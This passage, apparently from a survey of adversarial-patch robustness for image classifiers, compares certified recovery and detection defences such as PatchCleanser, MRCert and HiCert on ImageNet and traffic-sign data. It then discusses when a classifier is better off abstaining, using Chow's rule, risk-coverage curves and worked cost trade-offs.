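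CertMask reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch. If the certified figure meant certified recovery, it would be 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. Whether it does depends on how CertMask chooses a label. If all masked copies agree, it returns their label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label as certified. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

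The reasoning seems to be that exactly k copies are free of the patch, so the right label will appear k times. But the attacker can influence all the other copies and could make a wrong label appear exactly k times too. On a 70 sign with k = 6, six clean copies might get the label 70, six attacked copies the label 30, and the remaining 1,164 the label 50. The rule gives no reason to prefer 70 to 30.

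The rule can fail even without such careful design. Suppose a patch fools the classifier only while more than a quarter of it is visible. In CertMask's grid, neighbouring masks are 8 pixels apart in one direction, so some masks that just miss covering the whole patch leave at most 8 of its 32 rows showing. Those copies also get the right label, so it appears more than six times. The great majority of copies still get the attacker's label. Since no label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns the attacker's label, even though the classifier labelled every masked copy of the clean picture correctly.

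A proof could exclude such cases only by assuming more about the classifier, and the paper gives no such proof. The four theorems in its appendix are about the geometry of masks, not the label that the program returns. They establish when a mask covers a patch, the minimum number of masks needed to cover every position once and k times, and how close a simple layout comes to that minimum.

The scores also suggest that CertMask measures detection, which is easier than recovery. When Xiang and colleagues used their own masks for a single round and only required the defence to notice an attack, they certified 74.3% of ImageNet pictures, close to CertMask's 75.5%. If all the masked copies of a clean picture agree, a successful patch is guaranteed to cause a disagreement, which is enough for a warning but does not show which of the conflicting labels is right. The 75.5% is therefore best read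 as a detection score, and PatchCleanser's 62.1% remains the better evidence of what a defence can recover.

### Certifying a picture that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean picture whose right label the tester knows. A camera on the road has no guarantee that its picture is clean, and no known label. One could use the classifier's own answer as the label and certify a picture whenever every pair of masks leaves that answer unchanged, but this fails when a patch has changed the answer, which is when a certificate would be most useful. If a patch has changed the answer from 70 to 30, the mask that covers the patch brings back 70, so the answers no longer all agree. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attack on a certified picture fools the base classifier, the attacked version can't be certified in this way.

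A certificate for a picture that may have been attacked should guarantee that the defence gives the same label to that picture and to every picture that differs from it by one patch. If the picture was attacked, its clean original is one of those pictures, so the defence would have given the original the same label. That label is right if the defence classifies the original correctly.

The certificate has to cover pictures with two patches, because a second patch can be added to an attacked picture. MRCert therefore applies more masks in stages. If every pair of masks leaves the classifier's original answer unchanged, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, which suggests that the first mask has removed a single patch. If there is none, it looks for two masks that pass the same test, in case there are two patches.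 If that fails too, it returns the original answer.

MRCert certifies an answer from the opening check only if any three masks leave it unchanged. It certifies a label recovered from a picture with one patch only if there is a first mask after which any three further masks leave the label unchanged. The first of these four masks removes the existing patch, another can remove any patch added later, and the other two rule out false candidates, as the second mask does in PatchCleanser. If a clean picture keeps its right label under every set of four masks, MRCert is guaranteed to return and certify the right label for that picture and for every version of it with one patch.

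Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, which covered 0.5% of each picture. The base classifier got 14.6% of the attacked pictures right. MRCert got 62.4% right and certified the right label for 44.2%. Of the pictures where the attack fooled the base classifier, MRCert certified the right label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE, as expected, certified none.

The four-mask condition held for 38.7% of clean pictures, and no attack with a patch of this size can prevent MRCert from recovering and certifying their labels. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35.1%, which covers only pictures where the attack worked on the base classifier. With a 32-pixel patch, the condition held for only 15.6% of clean pictures.

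Voting defences can also certify attacked pictures, but the clean picture then needs an even larger lead. In the example with 224 bands, a patch can reduce the lead by 100 and the attacked picture must still lead by more than 100, so the clean picture would need a lead of more than 200 out of 224 votes. The voting defence that Zhou and colleagues tested guaranteed certificates for 12.1% of pictures with a 32-pixel patch, and its clean accuracy was about ten points lower than MRCert's.

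### The defences side by side

The table compares the main defences on ImageNet with one patch of 32 by 32 pixels. It lists speeds on one workstation graphics card where comparable measurements exist.

| Defence | Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified recovery | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Transformer (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| Voting over bands | ResNet | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
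| BagCert | BagNet variant | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181 |
| PatchGuard | BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| Smoothed ViT | Transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ECViT | Transformer | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
| PatchCURE, fast | ViT-B, local attention | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, same training data | ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, original | ViT-B, extra training data | 83.9% | 62.1% | – |
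| MRCert | PatchCURE's transformer | 81.3% | 39.5% | – |
| CertMask | ViT-B | 84.5% | Not proved (75.5% reported) | – |

Part of the improvement from top to bottom comes from better base models and training. When Xiang and colleagues applied double masking to a BagNet with 17-pixel windows, trained with a newer recipe and random masks, they certified 44.1% of pictures, compared with PatchGuard's 26.0%. Network design was therefore only part of what limited the older defences. MRCert's figure is lower because it meets a stricter condition, in which certificates do not depend on knowing that the input is clean.

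### The proofs depend on coping with covered regions

PatchCleanser's condition is that the classifier still gives the right label when one or two blank squares cover parts of an unattacked picture. For a 2% patch, two squares can hide up to 16% of the picture. Certified recovery therefore depends directly on the simplest form of occlusion robustness, in which the cover is uniform.

This is why the base model matters so much. Without special training, PatchCleanser certified 59.4% of ImageNet pictures with a vision transformer but 41.6% with a ResNet, although their clean accuracy differed by only about 2.5 points. Training the ResNet on pictures with random blank squares raised its figure to 53.0%. On photographs of house numbers, each labelled with a single digit, the same kind of training raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Before that training, the ResNet was already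 96.6% accurate on clean house numbers with the defence in place, so nobody could have spotted the problem from its clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues cite a later training method that selects especially harmful masks, with which a transformer reached 64.9% certified accuracy on ImageNet.

Traffic signs show the dependence even more clearly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 pictures of German signs in 43 classes, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A normally trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of the clean pictures correctly, but the defence certified only 4.8%. A smaller network misclassified about 3% of the pictures when a mask was near the border, and 50% to 59% with any of the four masks over the centre. With that network, the defence could not certify any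 of the 651 speed-limit pictures, because the central masks hide the digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller network. The ResNet's clean accuracy with the defence in place fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They also attacked the pictures with patches designed for the undefended networks:

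| Network and training | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, on masks | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, on masks | 80.7% | 85.7% |

On normally trained networks, PatchCleanser slightly reduced accuracy under attack because the networks misread too many masked copies. Mask training alone did not reliably help either. The small network trained on masks did worse against patches than the normally trained one until PatchCleanser was added. PatchCleanser's masking procedure turns robustness to blank squares into robustness to hostile patterns.

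It is less clear what the networks learned to use when a mask hides the centre of a sign. They may have learned to use any part of a digit that is still visible, which would be good evidence. They may also have learned to rely on the background or on quirks of the dataset, which would raise the certified score on this test set but might fail on other roads. Saxena and colleagues do not report how many speed-limit signs they could certify after the new training, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

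Some pairs of pictures cannot both have a valid recovery certificate, however the classifier is trained. If a patch can turn a picture of a 70 sign into an exact copy of a picture of a genuine 30 sign, a defence that certifies 70 for the first picture must misread the second as 70.

Certified accuracy also varies widely between classes. With PatchCleanser, it was 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs, but 4% for screens and Appenzeller mountain dogs. It was generally higher for large objects than for small ones, which a single patch may cover completely.

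### What the guarantees leave out

A masking proof holds only up to a chosen patch size, so it is safer to overestimate that size. Doing so barely lowers clean accuracy, but it does reduce certified accuracy. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch 64 pixels wide, and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture.

The guarantee can also cover patches of other shapes, but it then holds for fewer pictures. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from long thin strips to squares. On a sample of 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against a square of the same area.

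Defending against several patches is harder still, because the defender must allow for every combination of positions. Removing two patches takes two masks, and the second round takes two more. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 66,711 ways to apply up to four, compared with 666 ways to apply up to two. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of pictures against a single patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, which cover the same total area.

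Computing time limits certification even for a single patch. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each, and PatchCleanser took about as long. That is acceptable for testing a model in advance, but too slow for a car that has to certify each camera frame as it arrives.

The proofs assume that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged. A printed sticker may cast a shadow or slightly change the camera's exposure, and an attacker could add faint noise to the rest of the image. The masks do not remove these changes, so a certificate against patches gives no guarantee against noise of even one brightness step across the image.

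## How can a model be proved to raise a warning instead of a wrong answer?

A camera system that cannot work out what is under a sticker may still be able to hand the decision to the driver. Certified detection has this more modest goal. If a picture is certified, the defence is guaranteed to raise a warning whenever the model misreads a patched version of it. An attacker may still be able to cause warnings, and the defence may also warn about pictures that nobody has touched.

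### The basic rule and its proof

The simplest defence uses PatchCleanser's grid of 36 masks, at least one of which must cover the patch. It classifies the whole picture and the 36 masked copies, and warns if any copy gets a different label from the whole picture. Otherwise it returns the label. A tester certifies a clean, labelled picture if all 36 copies get the right label.

The proof has four steps:

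1. An attacker adds a patch to a certified picture. Some mask M in the grid covers the patch.
2. M blanks every pixel that the attacker changed, so the attacked picture under M is identical to the clean picture under M.
3. The clean picture under M gets the right label, because the picture is certified. The attacked picture under M therefore gets the right label too.
4. If the whole attacked picture gets a wrong label, that label differs from the one under M, and the defence warns.

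One round of masks is enough for a detection defence because it doesn't have to determine which label is right. Suppose the classifier labels 30 masked copies of a speed-limit sign "30" and six "70". The sign could be a 70 sign with a patch that six of the masks disable, or a 30 sign with a patch that works only under those six masks. A recovery defence has to tell these cases apart, and PatchCleanser needs a second mask to do it. A detection defence warns in both cases. It needs 37 runs of the classifier to give an answer, while PatchCleanser may need 666. The certificate is also easier to obtain, because the classifier only has to handle one blank square at a time.

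The same reasoning limits what an attacker can do to pictures that have no certificate. If the defence raises no warning, every masked copy got the same label as the whole picture, including the copy under M. So the label it returns must be one that the classifier gives to the clean picture with a single blank square on it, whatever the patch shows. If the classifier labels a 70 sign as 70 or 30 depending on which part is blank, a patch might produce a 30 without a warning, but never a 100. Detection, like recovery, therefore depends on how well the classifier labels pictures that are partly covered by a blank square.

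### From Minority Reports to transformers

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach with a less strict rule. Its masks are two pixels wider than the patch and move one pixel at a time, so nine neighbouring masks each cover the whole patch, wherever it is. Each block of nine masked copies casts a vote only if all nine get the same label, and the defence warns if two different labels receive votes. A few scattered misreadings of a clean picture therefore cause no warning, whereas the basic rule would warn after a single one. A refined version drops the copy with the lowest confidence in each block and counts a vote if the average confidence of the rest reaches a threshold.

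A picture is certified only if every block votes for the right label. If even one abstains, an attacker might put the patch there and control all the other votes. On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, a strict threshold left 92.4% of clean pictures correctly labelled without a warning and certified 43.8%. A loose threshold certified 77.6%, but left only 78.8% of clean pictures correctly labelled without a warning. McCoyd and colleagues trained the network on pictures with random blank squares and gave it a map of the hidden pixels as an extra input. The defence hardly worked without this training, which left accuracy on uncovered pictures unchanged at 92.5%.

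False alarms explain much of detection's apparent advantage over recovery. Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of ImageNet pictures with Minority Reports, the one-round defence. But when they compared it with PatchCleanser at a similar clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%.

The original version of Minority Reports was also far too slow for large pictures. A 2% patch on a 224-pixel picture requires 36,481 masks, and processing them took about 49 seconds per picture on a fast graphics card. At that speed, checking ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would take four weeks.

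*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduces computation by masking the network's features instead of the picture. It uses BagNet, in which a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The slow part of the network runs once, and only the last step runs again for each mask. On CIFAR-10, this took about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports.

PatchGuard++ also ignores masked copies whose confidence is below a threshold, which prevents many false alarms, so the certificate requires every masked copy to be right with confidence above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 28.0% to 39.0%, while the share of clean pictures answered correctly without a warning fell only from 62.9% to 60.9%.

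*ScaleCert*, by Han, Xu and colleagues, reduces the number of masks instead. It keeps only the strongest 10% to 20% of the activations in an early layer of the network. Pixels that feed only discarded activations cannot affect the answer, so the defence tests only masks that touch the remaining regions, which usually leaves fewer than 100 masks. The idea came from the observation that patches work by causing unusually strong early activations. When Han and colleagues designed patches to avoid causing these, the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%.

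ScaleCert's guarantee is less secure than the others. Han and colleagues give a proof but acknowledge that the method may fail on rare pictures that violate its assumptions. A patch can change which activations are strongest, and therefore which masks the defence tests, so a complete proof is harder than it would be for a fixed grid.

*PatchCensor* (2021) and ViP apply the basic rule to vision transformers, which handle missing pieces of an image better. ViP uses a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer first trained to reconstruct images with most of their pieces removed. The table compares these methods on ImageNet with a 2% patch.

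| Defence | Network | Clean pictures answered correctly without a warning | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | BagNet | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | ResNet-50 | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| PatchCensor | Transformer | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| ViP | Transformer (MAE) | 74.6% | 74.6% |

The usual clean accuracy figures for PatchCensor and ViP are higher, at 82% to 84%, because they include right answers that come with a warning. Under the basic rule, a right answer comes without a warning only when all the masked copies get the right label. This is also the condition for a certificate, so the two columns must match.

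### Detecting harm and detecting change

These defences have two different goals. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ aim to detect all harm, so that any patched version of a certified picture that gets a wrong label triggers a warning. PatchCensor and ViP aim to detect all changes. They certify a picture if every masked copy gets the same label as the whole picture, whether or not that label is right, and guarantee a warning whenever a patch changes the label.

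The two guarantees differ only when the model misreads the clean picture. Suppose a model reads a certain 50 sign as 80, with or without masks. A defence that detects changes can certify this picture, and a patched version that the model still reads as 80 passes without a warning because the label hasn't changed. If the model misreads a sign but reads some masked copies differently, the clean picture triggers a warning. An attacker might remove that warning with a patch that makes the model read every copy as the same wrong label.

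Harm is the better target for safety, because a car that reads a 50 sign as 80 is in danger whether or not a patch caused the mistake. But the basic rule protects almost none of the pictures that a model misreads. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested an MAE classifier on ImageNet in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, and it misread 8,751 of the 50,000 pictures. A certificate against all harm requires every masked copy of a picture to get the right label, which happened for only one of the misread pictures.

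### Stopping attackers from causing warnings

An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working may not need to cause a wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can force Minority Reports to abstain every time. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) criticises certified detection for using its fallback too often. The basic rule cannot avoid this, because it must raise a warning for any patch that would have changed the answer on a certified picture.

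*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs two recovery defences side by side. One is a slightly modified PatchCleanser, and the other takes a vote over small views of the picture. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label. It warns if the two defences' labels differ, or if PatchCleanser falls back on the most common label from its first round of masks, a label that has no guarantee.

If both defences certify the same label for a clean picture, both will return that label whatever patch of the assumed size is added, so they cannot disagree and cause a warning. Zhou and colleagues call this guarantee "unwavering". It held for 39.5% of ImageNet pictures against patches covering 2% of the picture.

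CrossCert can certify detection for more pictures than that, because the two defences only need to avoid making the same mistake. For each defence, the tester lists every combination of patch position and wrong label that might get through. If the lists have no combination in common, the defences disagree whenever either gives a wrong label, and CrossCert warns. This certified 63.2% of pictures, only 5.4 points more than the 57.8% for which its PatchCleanser component could guarantee the right label. ViP certified more pictures with less computation, so CrossCert's main advantage is the unwavering guarantee, which matters most where a needless stop is expensive or dangerous.

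### HiCert: treating low confidence as a warning sign

Zhou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the main weakness of the basic rule with a German 50 km/h sign. The classifier reads the whole picture correctly, but under some masks it reads 100. An attacker can put a patch where one of these masks covers it, and design the patch so that the classifier also reads 100 on the whole picture and all the other masked copies. All the labels then agree, and the basic rule returns 100 without a warning.

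No rule that checks only whether the labels agree can fix this. A genuine 100 sign can produce the same result, with the whole picture and all 36 copies labelled 100. A rule that warned about the attacked sign would also warn about the genuine one and every other picture on which the labels agree.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that when a masked copy of an ImageNet picture gets a wrong label, the classifier's confidence in that label is usually fairly low. Their defence, HiCert, therefore sets a confidence threshold τ between 0 and 1 and uses two rules:

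- It warns if any masked copy has a different label from the whole picture, or has a confidence below τ.
- It certifies a clean, labelled picture if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below τ.

The proof again starts from the mask M that covers the patch, under which the attacked and clean pictures are identical. If the copy masked with M gets the right label, a wrong answer for the whole picture disagrees with that label, so HiCert warns. If the copy gets a wrong label, its confidence must be below τ, because the picture is certified. M hides everything the attacker changed, so the attacker cannot raise that confidence, and HiCert warns even if all the labels agree.

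Suppose the model reads some masked copies of the 50 sign as 100, each with a confidence of at most 0.6. With τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies the sign. If the model's confidence on one of those copies were 0.9, HiCert could not certify the sign.

PatchGuard++ ignores a copy if the network's confidence on it is below the threshold, while HiCert treats low confidence as a reason to warn. With the same network and a threshold of 0.8, PatchGuard++ gives the right answer for 39.6% of ImageNet pictures with no warning and no certificate. HiCert certifies these same pictures, but also warns about them when they are clean.

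### What HiCert gains and what it gives up

The table shows what happens to 1,000 untouched ImageNet pictures under each rule, with the same MAE classifier and the same masks for a 2% patch. The last column counts all certified pictures, including those the classifier misclassifies. Some rows do not add up because of rounding.

| Rule | Right, no warning | Right, with warning | Wrong, no warning | Wrong, with warning | Certified |
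|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 825 | 0 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.8 | 820 | 5 | 172 | 3 | 424 |
| Basic rule | 693 | 132 | 66 | 109 | 693 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 614 | 211 | 37 | 138 | 816 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 424 | 401 | 11 | 165 | 938 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 137 | 688 | 2 | 173 | 975 |

The basic rule answers 759 of the 1,000 pictures without a warning and gets 66 of them wrong, so 91.3% of these answers are correct. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 answers 435 without a warning and gets 11 wrong, so 97.5% are correct. However, it also warns about 48.6% of the pictures that the classifier labels correctly, compared with 16.0% for the basic rule.

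Certified accuracy, which counts only pictures that the classifier reads correctly, rises from 69.3% with the basic rule to 82.0% with HiCert, close to the maximum of 82.5% set by the classifier's own accuracy. However, the HiCert figure includes pictures that trigger a warning even when nobody has tampered with them. These make up 396 of the 820 correctly read pictures that HiCert certifies. HiCert adds protection for 127 of them, which the basic rule could not certify. The basic rule already certified the other 269 and answered them without a warning, so on these pictures HiCert only loses useful answers.

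When the threshold is 1, HiCert certifies every picture and warns about every picture. High certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a warning system works well unless the false alarm rate is also reported.

The strongest argument for HiCert is that it leaves far fewer pictures without a certificate, and an attacker might be able to turn any of those into a silent wrong answer. The basic rule leaves 307 of the 1,000 pictures without a certificate. HiCert at a threshold of 0.8 leaves only 62, but gives up 269 right answers on untouched pictures. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves 25 but gives up another 287 right answers, which seems a poor trade-off unless silent errors are extremely harmful.

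Pictures without certificates appear to be highly vulnerable to real attacks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures from each of three datasets, with up to 80 random starts and 150 steps per start. They counted a defence as beaten on a picture if any patched version got a wrong label without a warning. In one comparison on ImageNet, HiCert at 0.8 withstood the attacks on 94% of pictures, compared with 67.2% for the basic rule. The 500 pictures were chosen at random, so they probably include some that the classifier mislabelled even before the attack.

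The attack targeted only the classifier, not the defences, but with a 32-pixel patch it still beat the basic rule on almost all the ImageNet pictures that the rule could not certify. The certificates were therefore at most slightly too cautious on this dataset. Traffic signs were harder to attack, and the basic rule failed on 6.8% to 18.8% of them, depending on patch size.

HiCert runs the classifier no more times than the basic rule does. With 36 masks, it took 155 milliseconds per picture, compared with 4 milliseconds for the classifier alone. Using four larger masks instead cut this to 20 milliseconds. The share of certified pictures barely changed, but the rate of false alarms rose by about 5%.

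### What silence does not guarantee

Like PatchCleanser's certificate, a certificate against all harm requires a clean picture and its correct label, so a system on the road cannot determine whether a camera frame is an altered version of a certified picture. If the model raises no warning, its answer may be right, or the frame may come from a picture that the defence never protected. The certified share of a test set indicates how common such pictures are, provided that the test set resembles what the camera records on the road.

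The proof also fails at its first step if no mask covers the whole patch, as when a van hides half the sign. Part of the patch then stays visible in every masked copy, and all the copies may agree on the same wrong label. A defender can use larger masks to cover larger patches. When the assumed patch grew from 16 to 112 pixels wide, HiCert kept more than 90% of its certified accuracy on ImageNet, while the basic rule kept 65.6%.

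Defending against several patches requires several masks on each copy. Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert with patches that covered 1% of the picture in total. With one square patch, certified accuracy was 82.0%, and HiCert raised a warning on 47.1% of the clean pictures it classified correctly. With two squares, certified accuracy fell slightly to 80.2%, but the warning rate rose to 61.2%. With a single rectangle of any shape, certified accuracy was 81.1% and the warning rate was 55.6%. Harder threats mainly increase false alarms, which certified accuracy does not measure.

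### Disagreement and missing evidence

These warnings mean that an answer changes, or becomes uncertain, when the defence hides another part of the picture. This is different from finding that the picture contains too little evidence, since a warning can appear when there is enough evidence and be absent when there is too little.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a warning about an unaltered photograph. The classifier correctly labels the photograph "combination lock", but when a mask covers the dial, the label changes to "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. The new label is reasonable, because nothing visible in the masked copy distinguishes a combination lock from a padlock. HiCert still warns about the original photograph because the label changed, and it cannot issue a certificate because the confidence in the new label is high. In another example, a picture labelled "flagpole"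 also contains a church, and the classifier labels it "church" with a confidence of 0.96 when the flag is masked.

The opposite failure is a guess made without a warning. Suppose grey tape covers the first digit of a 70 sign, and the classifier has learned to answer 30 for any image with a red ring and a zero. Masks elsewhere on the image may leave that answer unchanged, and a mask over the tape only replaces one blank area with another. If all the masked copies get the label 30 with high confidence, neither the basic rule nor HiCert raises a warning.

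The basic certificate even rewards guessing, because it requires the right label under every mask, including one that hides the only digit distinguishing a 70 sign from a 30 sign. A classifier can label that masked sign correctly only by using some other clue or by guessing. On German traffic signs, the classifier labeled 97.5% of clean pictures correctly, but the basic rule certified only 74.3% of pictures. Masks that cover the digits are a likely reason for the gap, since they also caused most of PatchCleanser's failures on such signs.

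HiCert's certificate is closer to the goal of answering only while enough evidence remains. It allows a masked copy to get the wrong label as long as the classifier is unsure, so the classifier no longer has to guess a hidden digit correctly to get a certificate. With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 91.7% of the traffic signs. But it relies on the confidence the classifier reports, and an ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among a fixed list of labels that does not include "cannot tell". Covering the dial did not make the classifier unsure, because "padlock" was on the list and fitted the rest of the picture.

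## When is refusing better than answering, and what does it cost?

When a model refuses to answer, a driver has to take over, a doctor has to read a scan a second time, or a gate stays shut for someone who should get in. Whether refusing is still better than answering depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and how much more harm a wrong answer does than no answer.

### A rule for when to refuse

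Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a refusal costs c and an error costs k. If the model has a probability p of being wrong, answering costs p × k on average, while refusing always costs c. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p > c/k.

This is Chow's rule, which grew out of early work on character recognition. If an error is ten times as harmful as a refusal, the model should refuse whenever p exceeds 10%. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also assigns a penalty to correct answers, which can be subtracted from both c and k.

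When a sticker hides the first digit of a sign that is equally likely to read 30, 50 or 70, any guess has a two-thirds chance of being wrong, so the model should refuse unless refusing does more than two-thirds as much harm as an error.

The model doesn't need an exact estimate of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels, where the penalty for refusing is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The model should answer if either label has a probability above 0.8, so it doesn't matter whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The penalties can also vary from picture to picture, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Refusing to read a sign does little harm in a car park and perhaps a lot on a motorway.

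The main difficulty is estimating p, the probability that the answer is wrong. The classifier that mistook a banana for a toaster was 99% confident, so anyone who trusted that figure would have estimated p as 1% and let it answer.

### Choosing an error rate instead of a price

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that meaningful costs are often hard to set, for instance for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead rank pictures by the model's confidence and let it answer only those above a threshold. A designer can then plot selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold and pick an acceptable point on the resulting risk-coverage curve.

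The error rate at a given coverage depends on how one measures confidence. At 60% coverage, an ImageNet classifier had a 10% error rate when pictures were ranked by its highest output probability, but more than 20% when they were ranked by how much its output varied as random units were switched off.

They also turn a point on the curve into a guarantee. Their procedure takes a fresh set of labelled pictures and searches for a threshold that meets a target error rate. At each threshold it tries, it counts the errors e among the m pictures the model answers, and calculates the highest true error rate b that could plausibly have produced so few:

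Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/s.

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures from m, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and s is the number of thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1%. With 5,000 labelled pictures, the search tries 13 thresholds, and even if all 1,000 answers are correct, the guarantee is only that the true error rate is below 0.94%.

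On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 93.5% accuracy could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while answering 78.6% of pictures, or at most 5% while answering 96.0%. On ImageNet, the guaranteed error rate was at most 2% while answering almost 60% of pictures, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses.

The proof assumes that the labelled pictures and the future ones are random draws from the same source. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the pictures, or when the first snowfall of the winter changes how signs look. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all pictures. If one sign in 200 has a sticker on it, the model can misread every such sign with high confidence and still keep its errors below 1%.

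### Refusal when conditions change

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for a better ranking under such shifts. Let p_c(x) be how common a picture like x is among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how common it is among those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best score for ranking pictures is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). Among all rules that refuse a given share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

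Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it. Using the network's internal features, they measure how close a picture is to training pictures that the network classified correctly and to those it misclassified. They then add the gap between the network's two highest label scores.

They tested this with a CLIP model on ImageNet and six variants of it, including sketches and corrupted photographs. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate was 8.4% using the highest output probability and 5.0% using the new score. Using the gap between the top two labels, without any distances, gave 5.7%, so this simple change accounts for most of the improvement.

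Even a perfect ranking does not determine where to put the threshold. The odds that an answer is right equal the ratio multiplied by the classifier's overall odds of being right. If an error is as bad as 11 refusals, Chow's rule requires odds of at least 10 to 1. When the classifier is right nine times out of ten, a ratio of about 1.1 is enough. If bad weather cuts its accuracy to one half, the ratio must be at least 10. A threshold chosen in good weather would then be far too lenient, and detecting this would require labels from the snowstorm, which the model does not have. Heng and Soh's method therefore improves refusal under shift but does not restore the guarantee.

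### One decision worked through

The test of HiCert by Zhou and colleagues provides figures for a real choice. The basic agreement rule warns when hiding part of a picture changes the label, and HiCert also warns when it leaves the classifier unsure. On 1,000 untouched ImageNet pictures, the basic rule makes 66 silent errors and gives 241 warnings. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 makes 11 silent errors and gives 565 warnings. If each warning counts as a refusal with a cost of 1 and each silent error costs k, the totals are

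basic rule: 66k + 241
HiCert: 11k + 565.

They are equal when 55k = 324, so HiCert is better once an error is more than about 5.9 times as bad as a refusal. Chow's rule gives the same threshold. HiCert adds 324 warnings, and 55 of them (17%) are on pictures the classifier gets wrong. Refusing all 324 is worthwhile if c/k is below 17%, which means k is above 5.9.

An operator has more than two options, however, because HiCert's threshold is adjustable. The table shows which setting is cheapest at each price.

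| Rule | Silent errors | Warnings | Cheapest when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 175 | 0 | less than 2.2 refusals |
| Basic rule | 66 | 241 | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| HiCert, 0.5 | 37 | 349 | 3.7 to 5.4 |
| HiCert, 0.6 | 27 | 403 | 5.4 to 7.1 |
| HiCert, 0.7 | 18 | 467 | 7.1 to 14 |
| HiCert, 0.8 | 11 | 565 | 14 to 33 |
| HiCert, 0.9 | 2 | 861 | 33 to about 65 |

Above about 65, it is cheapest to refuse every picture, which means not using the classifier at all. (The last boundary is rough because it depends on a very small number of errors.)

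All these prices are for untouched pictures. Suppose that a share a of the pictures carries a patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels, and that the attacker picks them at random. As a worst case, assume that every attacked picture without a certificate becomes a silent error and that every other attacked picture causes a warning. Per 1,000 attacked pictures, that means 307 errors and 693 warnings for the basic rule, and 62 errors and 938 warnings for HiCert at 0.8. The two rules then cost the same when

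k = (324 − 79a)/(55 + 190a).

The break-even point falls only from 5.9 to 5.7 if 1% of pictures carry a patch, but to 4.3 if 10% do and to 1 if all do. An operator who expects few attacks should therefore choose between these rules mainly by how they handle ordinary pictures, unless errors caused by an attacker would do much more harm than accidental ones.

Assuming that attackers pick pictures at random makes both rules look safer than they are against an attacker who can choose. Such an attacker will look for one of the 62 pictures that HiCert leaves open to attack and use it repeatedly.

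### Refusal against an attacker

An attacker who can choose any picture can make an average error rate meaningless, so some researchers have tried to rule out confident errors altogether. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, by Brown and colleagues, proposed a bird-or-bicycle contest in which a single confident error was enough to defeat a defence. Defenders had to publish their code and trained models. Attackers could submit any picture, including photographs, 3D renderings and collages, and won if all the human judges agreed on one label and the model gave the other. Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers had offered a prize for breaking it.

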